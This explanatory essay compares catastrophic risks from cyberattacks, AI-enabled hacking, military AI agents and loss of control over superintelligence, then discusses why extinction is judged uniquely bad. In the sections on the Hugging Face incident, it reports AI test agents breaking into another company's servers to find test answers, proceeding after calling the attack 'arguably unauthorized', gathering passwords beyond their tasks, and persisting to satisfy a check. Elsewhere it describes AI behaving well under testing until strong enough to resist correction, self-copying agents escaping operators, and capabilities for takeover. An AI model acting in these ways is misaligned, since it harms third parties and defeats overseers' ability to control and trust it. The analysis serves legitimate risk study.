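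In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to the news site The Record (*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). The financial loss was two and a half times that from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, but the theft moved wealth from its owners to the thieves, whereas the shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover stopped cars from being built. We can't learn much from either event about how many people a cyberattack could kill. The hospital attacks were probably far deadlier than either, although many never made the national news.

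### Insurers' worst cases

Insurers have a financial interest in imagining attacks much worse than any on record. The insurance market Lloyd's (2023) worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system. They estimated that the world would lose $2.2 trillion of output over five years in the mildest of three scenarios and $16 trillion in the most extreme. The weighted average of the three was $3.5 trillion.

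Even the mildest version would cost more than 200 times as much as NotPetya. Lloyd's puts its probability at 3.32% and that of the most extreme version at 0.12%. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion. Lloyd's describes these probabilities as the chance of an attack within five years, but also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would make 3.32% the chance in a single year. The expected loss is either $28 billion or $140 billion a year, depending on which description is right.

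The probabilities are based on little history. Lloyd's acknowledges that nobody has ever seen attacks of this kind, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's says one would be hard to carry out, partly because most payment companies run their own software, and so have few weaknesses in common, and because they already deal with outages and corrupted data routinely. It also expects the world economy to recover fully by the third year.

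Lloyd's (2024) used the same approach to estimate the cost of a pandemic at $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, with an average of $13.6 trillion, nearly four times the average for a cyberattack. Both models measure only lost output, not deaths. On lost output alone, the $16 trillion cyberattack would pass the $10 trillion threshold that Bostrom and Cirkovic use for a global catastrophe.

Other insurance figures look much smaller, partly because they count only losses that insurers would pay. A model reported by Carrier Management (2019) put insured losses at $14.6 billion for a 1-in-100-year event. The most likely disaster it included was a mass theft of data from an email provider. Currat and colleagues report that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents.

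Cyber insurance prices were still falling in October 2026, despite warnings about AI from the head of the bank JPMorgan (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). These prices are a poor guide to the worst cases, because insurers cap what they pay on each policy and often exclude attacks by states. The reinsurer Swiss Re considers extreme losses across many customers too large for private companies to carry (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*).

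### What it would take to kill millions

In the worked example, a country of 100 million would reach one million deaths after about six weeks if the daily toll kept rising, or after almost three years if it stayed steady. An attacker who wanted to kill millions would therefore have to cut off power or water to a very large population and keep it off for weeks or months while engineers tried to restore it. The attack would also have to be so widespread that neighbouring regions could not help.

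Even a worldwide blackout might not kill an extreme number of people. If every country suffered deaths at the rate Puerto Rico did, about seven million people would die, which is fewer than one in a thousand. The rate could be much higher because no country would have fuel or generators to spare for others. But to cause a blackout lasting months in every country at once, attackers would have to break thousands of separately run systems, many of which use different equipment.

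The best-known attack on a power grid was much smaller. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had disabled the controls, but the lines and transformers still worked, so crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The blackout ended within about six hours.

An outage could last much longer if the attack damaged machinery. Currat and colleagues describe an attack on a German steel mill that led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace and did massive damage. A utility can reinstall its software in days, but a large transformer may take a year or more to replace. The claim that a cyberattack could kill millions is most plausible if attackers could destroy hard-to-replace equipment in many places at once, which no attack on record has come close to doing.

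Thomas Rid, a political scientist and one of the best-known sceptics, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no cyberattack had ever killed anyone. The hospital data make that claim hard to maintain today, but they support Rid's broader scepticism about scale, since the estimated toll is a few dozen Medicare patients over six years.

However, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The states with the most capable hackers have had good reason to hold back, because a victim of mass killing might retaliate with missiles. The record reflects what attackers chose to do in peacetime and in limited wars, so it doesn't show what they could do in a war where they no longer feared retaliation.

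### What AI changes

AI can make attacks cheaper and more frequent without making the worst attack any deadlier. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Currat and colleagues report that, given the same flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. But AI can also help defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws.

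The outcome depends on whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers use them, and hospitals and water utilities are often slow to update their software. In an August 2026 letter, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on such infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The companies also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

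Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a much larger event in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The essay, from September 2026, was partly a response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

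If the damage were $300 billion, it would be about 30 times that of NotPetya but only a seventh of that in Lloyd's mildest scenario. It would also exceed the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues treat as comparable to a million deaths, though Amodei does not predict a death toll. His estimate is an informed worry and does not come from a model, and he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI improves without better safeguards.

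Some critics have questioned Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made the case for concentrating power with Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Such doubts may be a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not show the forecast is wrong.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. Banks use it to confirm payments, and computers use it to check that an update comes from the software's maker. A weakness in a widely used method could therefore expose many otherwise unrelated systems at once, and this kind of shared failure makes an outage deadlier.

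On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had reported the findings to the US government and were withholding their methods.

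The companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they had joined Apple, Google, Microsoft and three other firms in backing the US government's call for a faster switch.

The methods are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much damage an attacker could do with them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other groups could find them too. But a replacement already exists, so the danger should shrink as more organisations adopt it. The danger is greatest for those that are slow to switch.

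#### Military AI agents

States might also build AI systems that attack infrastructure without human direction. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that this could lead to catastrophe well before anyone builds a superintelligence. They reason that states would aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians is a powerful means of coercion. A smaller country might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Rivalry could push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

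Unlike physical weapons, software does not run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar warn that an agent that escaped its operators might copy itself across the world. Defenders could not be sure they had removed it until they had found every copy, and removing them all might require rebuilding large parts of the telecommunications network.

Critics might say that AI agents are too unreliable to work without supervision, but Dubber and Lazar point out that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage with no intelligence. Critics might also say that defenders would notice such large programs moving between computers, but the two reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected promptly. Dubber and Lazar also doubt that a treaty could solve the problem, because software is easy to hide and copy.

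These replies make a persistent and expensive nuisance believable, but they do not show that it would kill people on a large scale. An agent that survives on thousands of office computers still has to reach the controls of a water plant, and staff may be able to disconnect the plant from the network. Dubber and Lazar also accept that AI systems in 2025 were weakest at planning and carrying out the final stage of an attack. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so this limit is less reassuring now. The paper's threshold for catastrophe is also lower than a million deaths. Its smallest example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people.

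### What can be repaired

Most cyberattacks change information and leave buildings and machines intact, so an engineer with a clean copy of the software can restore a computer to exactly the state it was in before. Attacked hospitals were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks, and even Lloyd's extreme scenario ends in a full recovery. Doctors have no equivalent way to return a patient to the state they were in before a disease.

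People can also fall back on older methods. Nurses can write on paper, and engineers can open valves by hand if the manual controls are still in place. Dubber and Lazar recommend that utilities keep these controls, divide their networks so that a failure in one part does not spread, and store essential records offline. These measures would work against both human attackers and AI agents, but they cost money and companies often neglect them.

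Some harm from a cyberattack, including deaths during an outage, is permanent even if every computer recovers. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and switching to better cryptography does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied and can later decrypt. If an attack destroys the only copies of land or bank records, courts may spend years working out who owns what.

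A whole society might also be unable to repair the damage. An outage might last so long that the engineers who know how to restart the grid leave in search of food, or a hidden AI agent might undo each repair. An attack on military computers could convince a government that it was under nuclear attack and lead it to launch its own missiles. Most of the deaths would then come from nuclear weapons and the famine that followed, and restoring the computers would not reverse that harm.

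## How losing control of a superintelligence could affect everyone

A disease eventually runs out of people it can reach, and engineers can repair most of what a cyberattack breaks. The argument that an uncontrolled superintelligence would have no such limit depends on five steps:

1. People build AI systems that surpass them at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that people did not intend.
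3. Those aims give the systems a reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. The systems can overcome the people who try to stop them.
5. Nobody can undo the outcome.

The argument fails if any step fails. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. If an AI system outdid every living mathematician, that alone would be little evidence that it could defeat an army.

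### Systems that surpass people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A developer who wants ten times as much computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and was better than any human player three days later.

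AI might also speed up its own development. If AI systems did most AI research, each advance could bring the next one sooner. This is called recursive self-improvement. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a possible result: a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed and running as millions of copies that can cooperate. At 50 times human speed, each copy would do a year's work in about a week. In January 2026, Amodei thought such a system might be one or two years away but stressed that it could take considerably longer.

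Newport (2026), a computer scientist, replies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. Newport thinks that making today's language models larger won't be nearly enough. However, developers did not fully understand today's systems before building them either. They trained larger models on more data, then found out what the models could do.

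Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more specific objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan also points out that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and release new versions only moderately faster. But he accepts that people could lose their role in this work if AI systems ever built their own successors without human involvement.

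These objections mostly concern timing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that many people accept together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The five-step argument requires only that superintelligence arrive eventually, whether in three years or in fifty, though an early arrival would leave people less time to prepare.

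### Aims that differ from ours

Intelligence does not guarantee good aims. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This means only that a superintelligence could have harmful aims, not that it probably would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI try to close that gap in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until it performs well in training, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and many different aims could produce the same performance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people inherited a taste for sweetness and later invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

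Developers have seen small versions of this problem for years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI agent that was supposed to learn to win a boat race. It earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to hit the same ones over and over and never finished.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for catastrophe relies on two different meanings of intelligence. A system able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question their own goals, but the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as only skill at reaching a fixed goal. The objection is good, but a system that questioned its goals might not adopt ours, just as a fraudster can understand honesty and give it no weight.

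Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects treating AI as something like a separate species. In their view, people would test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, and a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail early. Bostrom argues, however, that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Testing can't easily rule this out, because good behaviour would be compatible with both safe and dangerous aims. This possibility also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety in more capable systems.

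A superintelligence whose aims differ from humanity's may not be deadly. If it cared slightly about people, it might leave them a small part of the world to live in comfortably, since this would take few of its resources. People would then survive, but they might never again decide their own future.

### A reason to gain resources and resist correction

Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system can't finish its task after someone has switched it off, and more money, computing power and freedom to act would help with most tasks. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. In the best-known thought experiment, which Kasirzadeh retells, a superintelligence has the sole goal of making paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but it kills them so that they can't turn it off, and uses their bodies as raw material.

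The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) turned this idea into a detailed conditional argument about highly capable systems that plan ahead. Sienicki and Sienicki, who summarise it, emphasise that although control over resources might help a system reach its goal, it does not follow that every capable system must seek power. A system asked to book a flight would gain nothing by taking over the airline, but one asked to maximise a company's profits indefinitely might gain a great deal by removing anyone who could limit those profits.

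The strength of this step therefore depends on what developers build. A short task with a clear end gives a system little reason to seek power, but several companies are competing to build agents that can work for days or weeks on broad projects.

The motive also depends on the chance of success. A system that would probably lose a conflict with its developers does better by cooperating, but that could change as it becomes more capable.

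### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about the second and third steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had relaxed the safeguards that normally block hacking. Some agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers to the test. Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

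Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions. According to OpenAI's August findings, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first statement that the models had accessed four accounts on four other services.

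The known harm was small. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or software, but was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

What the agents wrote as they worked is more worrying than the damage. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Some agents dropped their own tasks and began gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

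The agents were also clumsy. They disrupted each other's work, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answers, to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Impossible tasks may have encouraged this persistence. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other.

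Experts disagree about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what the company intended. But neither believes the models had developed malicious goals. The loss-of-control argument does not depend on malice, so Woodward's reading offers little reassurance about future systems.

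Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor of public policy, says OpenAI appears to have monitored and isolated the agents poorly. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, considers this kind of test normal and thinks the change is in the models' abilities. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack". Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more incidents of this type. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to accept the implications.

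The incident was misalignment, but not loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI still had a clear way to regain control. An alert on 19 July, nine days after the agents obtained working Hugging Face passwords, prompted OpenAI to stop the tests and isolate the main model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a looser definition from the European Union's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI had not reliably directed its models, although it could shut them down.

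It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, since OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks and fewer safeguards than its public products have.

### Why an intelligent opponent might get past the usual limits

The harm from disease and cyberattack is limited partly because a pathogen or a computer worm does not plan. When a city closes its schools, a virus can't work out another way to reach the children. WannaCry could not have persuaded an engineer to leave a machine connected. An intelligent opponent could study each defence and combine several kinds of attack. It could cut off electricity to people sheltering from a disease, or deceive or bribe the staff of a water company that had gone back to manual controls.

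Human attackers plan too, but most want their own family, country or movement to survive, and they can catch the diseases they release. An AI system has no body to infect, and defenders would have to find every copy of it to stop it.

In a 2023 *Time* essay, Yudkowsky compared a conflict with a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program that no human can beat. The child can predict that the program will win without knowing which moves it will make. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas humanity would start with almost all the armies, factories and power stations. A weak player can beat a champion who starts with too few pieces, and nobody knows how large an advantage people would need against a superintelligence.

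Kapoor and colleagues criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle. They note that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption. AI may find a new drug quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. An attack would also face delays, because someone would have to build equipment, run experiments and win people's cooperation.

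This is a good reason to doubt a takeover within days, but a weaker reason to doubt a slower one. Some delays, such as those from drug trials, exist partly because companies obey the law. A system that ignored the law would avoid the legal delays, though it would still have to wait for physical processes.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, told the Associated Press that arguments about AI doomsdays were "sci-fi" and helped leading AI companies recruit. Like the doubts about Amodei's motives, his criticism does not show that the warnings are wrong. RAND's researchers more usefully tried to work out how an AI system could kill everyone.

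### RAND's study of extinction

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician wrote the study, which was published in 2025. Vermeer, the scientist, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for such a scenario. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone by any of three means, but did not consider whether it would try.

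| Means | Why some people would probably survive | What might overcome this |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, contaminate all farmland or raise as much ash as the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs | The team found nothing |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves | A combination of diseases, together with a way to reach those communities |
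| Climate change | People could move as far as the poles | Industrial production of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide |

It would be hard for a disease to kill the last few people. If a disease killed 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would remain. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%.

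An attacker who combined several diseases would probably still have to reach some survivors in another way. People who escaped one disease because they lived somewhere remote would probably escape a second for the same reason. If two diseases each killed 99.99% of people and their effects were independent, only 80 people would survive both (8 billion × 0.0001 × 0.0001). Because the effects would not be independent, more than 80 would probably survive.

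Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to continue the attack after society collapsed.

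The team judged that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing, but thought someone could plausibly create an AI system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The team found that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but could not rule it out, so the initial hypothesis did not fully hold.

According to the Associated Press, the RAND report said that strict safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present". That could change if armies gave AI a role in launch decisions or if a system gained unauthorised access.

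The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system already in control could easily kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would not need to hurry. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that assumes people are still fighting back. But the system would first have to take control from people, which would be difficult and would probably require the second and third capabilities on RAND's list.

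A system also might not need the first capability, the objective of causing extinction. It might cause extinction while pursuing another goal, as the imaginary paperclip maker does. The team studied only known dangers, and a superintelligence might invent another method, though nobody can estimate how effective it would be.

### Whether people could recover

Extinction is permanent, but a takeover that left people alive might not be. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and every realistic means of regaining it.

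Human tyrants grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. An AI system might have neither weakness, because it could copy itself to new computers indefinitely and machines could do the work of the soldiers and officials. If it also controlled communications, it could notice a rebellion early.

However, today's AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. A system that killed or enslaved these workers too soon might lose its electricity supply, which is why RAND included the ability to operate without humans. Until robots can do all this work, a general strike could be a powerful defence. This protection would fade as companies automated more of the supply chain, which they would have commercial reasons to do whether or not any AI system was planning a takeover.

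### Losing control gradually

Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people stop supervising it. Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, mass surveillance and economic disruption, slowly weaken institutions. A shock that a healthy society could have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

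*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to losing control that need not involve a collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to provide what people want. Voting and consumer choice would still exist, but they would no longer be backed by institutions' need for people.

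In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays workers 60 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while labour's share falls to 6%. Workers still receive 60 units and can buy as much as before if prices stay the same. But their choices have far less influence on what companies produce, because their wages are a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

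Absolute disempowerment is worse because if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, the same 60 units might no longer buy enough food. Shares in AI companies or government payments could protect people, but a state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would depend less on its citizens' goodwill.

AI could similarly remove a limit on the damage ideologies can do. An ideology that severely harms its followers tends to weaken the communities that spread it. But if AI systems created and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology could survive without any human followers.

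People could gradually lose control of AI even if no AI system plots against them. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, and the competitor can use its profits to lobby for weaker rules. Chin contrasts the misuse of weapons, where a person deliberately takes a fairly direct path to harm, with gradual loss of control, which is unintended and arises from many interacting agents. A company can refuse to serve a would-be poisoner, but it can't prevent gradual loss of control the same way because no single culprit is responsible.

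In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would let such a catastrophe happen. In the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people actually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before anyone builds it.

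This is a serious gap in the gradual scenarios, but past successes may be a poor guide to whether resistance would work against AI. Strikes worked because employers needed workers, and revolutions often succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI would remove this kind of leverage. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed while institutions still needed people, but economic growth might make the harm hard to see at that stage. The kind of conflict Jedlička expects could halt the process, but it could also do great damage itself.

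### Where the three dangers overlap

RAND counted an engineered disease among the most plausible routes to extinction, and an AI system outside human control might have to break into new computers to spread to them. Deaths from a disease or cyberattack launched by such a system would count towards two dangers, so adding up separate estimates for disease, cyberattack and loss of control may count them twice.

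An obedient AI system could also help a murderer. The Associated Press reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents deciding to end humanity than about people, groups or nations using AI to destroy their enemies. In the RAND report's scenario for a biological attack, humans were in charge throughout. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that might have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Such research can also lead to vaccines, so the person's purpose may be hard to judge from the request.

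If preventing misalignment only meant making AI systems do what their users want, it would not prevent misuse. A system that is safe in a murderer's hands has to refuse some instructions. But a system that resists its developers' attempts to correct it poses the danger described in the loss-of-control argument. Developers therefore have to decide whose instructions a system should follow, and when.

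The dangers can also make each other worse. Kasirzadeh includes threats to biological and digital security among the harms that might wear down a society before its collapse. A severe epidemic might lead a government to hand decisions to AI systems it had not properly tested, and a cyberattack might disable the monitoring that would have caught a misaligned AI. The attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a case of misalignment, since no human chose the target.

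## Why ending the human future is judged worse than killing most people

If extinction were bad only because of the deaths, killing everyone would be barely worse than killing almost everyone. Many philosophers think that most of the loss lies elsewhere, in everything that could no longer happen afterwards. The best-known argument for this comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, who compares three outcomes:

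1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. With today's population of eight billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors would add 80 million deaths. Measured by deaths, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit expected most people to judge the first difference greater, but he believed the second was far greater.

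Ending the human future is judged worse than killing most people because the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people might rebuild civilisation and continue its history. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history of civilisation lasted a day, less than a second of it would have passed so far.

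Parfit thought two groups would agree that ending the human future is worse than killing most people. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count the lost happiness of everyone who would never live. Other people care little about totals but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret the loss of future achievements. This second argument assumes that humanity's best work lies ahead, but it doesn't require counting lives.

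### Counting future lives

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses other species as a guide to how long humanity might last. Mammal species typically survive for about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000, which is equivalent to being 16 in an 80-year life.

On a modest estimate, humanity survives for the remaining 800,000 years, with a steady population of one billion and lives of 100 years. That makes eight trillion future lives, about a thousand times the number of people now alive.

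Bostrom also assumes a population of one billion, but one that lasts for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable. At a billion lives per century, that gives 10^16 lives, over a million times the present population. Bostrom calls this the most conservative of several estimates. Another, which includes settling space and running minds on computers, reaches 10^52 lives, but it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet and on the assumption that such minds would have experiences.

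Even the modest figure of eight trillion future lives is enough to support Parfit. If the survivors recover fully, the loss from a war that kills 99% of people is 7.92 billion lives. Killing the survivors too would add 80 million deaths and prevent the eight trillion future lives, a loss about 1,000 times as large.

This arithmetic gives a life that never begins the same weight as a life cut short. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it happens or on whether the person already exists. He also assumes that lives usually have positive value. If most future lives were miserable, a longer future would be worse. Ord is optimistic because life expectancy has doubled since 1830 and eight in ten people have escaped extreme poverty, but two centuries of progress are weak evidence about the next 8,000 centuries.

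Some of Ord's other reasons do not depend on these totals. One is that extinction would betray the past (Ord 2020, in *Existential risk*). People alive today inherited languages, crops and medicines from about a hundred billion predecessors, and would be the generation that failed to pass them on.

### How the public judges extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed, or between 80% and 100% killed. The researchers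 counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw altered versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

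| Version of the question | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Guaranteed excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

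The percentages show how many people found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit was right that most people don't, at least when they first hear the question. Schubert and colleagues think sympathy for the victims is one reason, since more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when the catastrophe made everyone sterile without killing anyone. But the effect of sterility in the US sample was small enough to be due to chance.

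The researchers also think that people neglect the long-term consequences until someone mentions them. That is plausible, but a reminder printed next to the question may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The last version also changed the facts by guaranteeing both recovery and a wonderful future. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average respondent expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The experiments therefore suggest that many people would agree with Parfit if they shared his hopes for the future, and that many currently don't.

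Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also found that people tend to call extinction bad without giving it special weight. In two American surveys and one Chinese one, 66% to 70% of people said extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. But when 251 Americans ranked eight problems for society to work on, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

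Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the stakes more vivid by asking some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Next, they asked the same question about extinction. The median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who had not considered the city first. But both groups gave extinction about the same priority over other problems, so people apparently don't set these priorities by working out what is at stake.

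### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

The most direct objection to Parfit is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did. It is hard to say whom this decision harmed, since the child never existed. If the same is true of the eight trillion future people in the modest estimate, killing the last 1% of humanity adds only 80 million deaths.

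People who hold this view can still care about future generations. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a lazy technician who doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands. The victims would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so the technician harmed them even though they didn't exist yet. Extinction differs because it leaves no later generation to harm.

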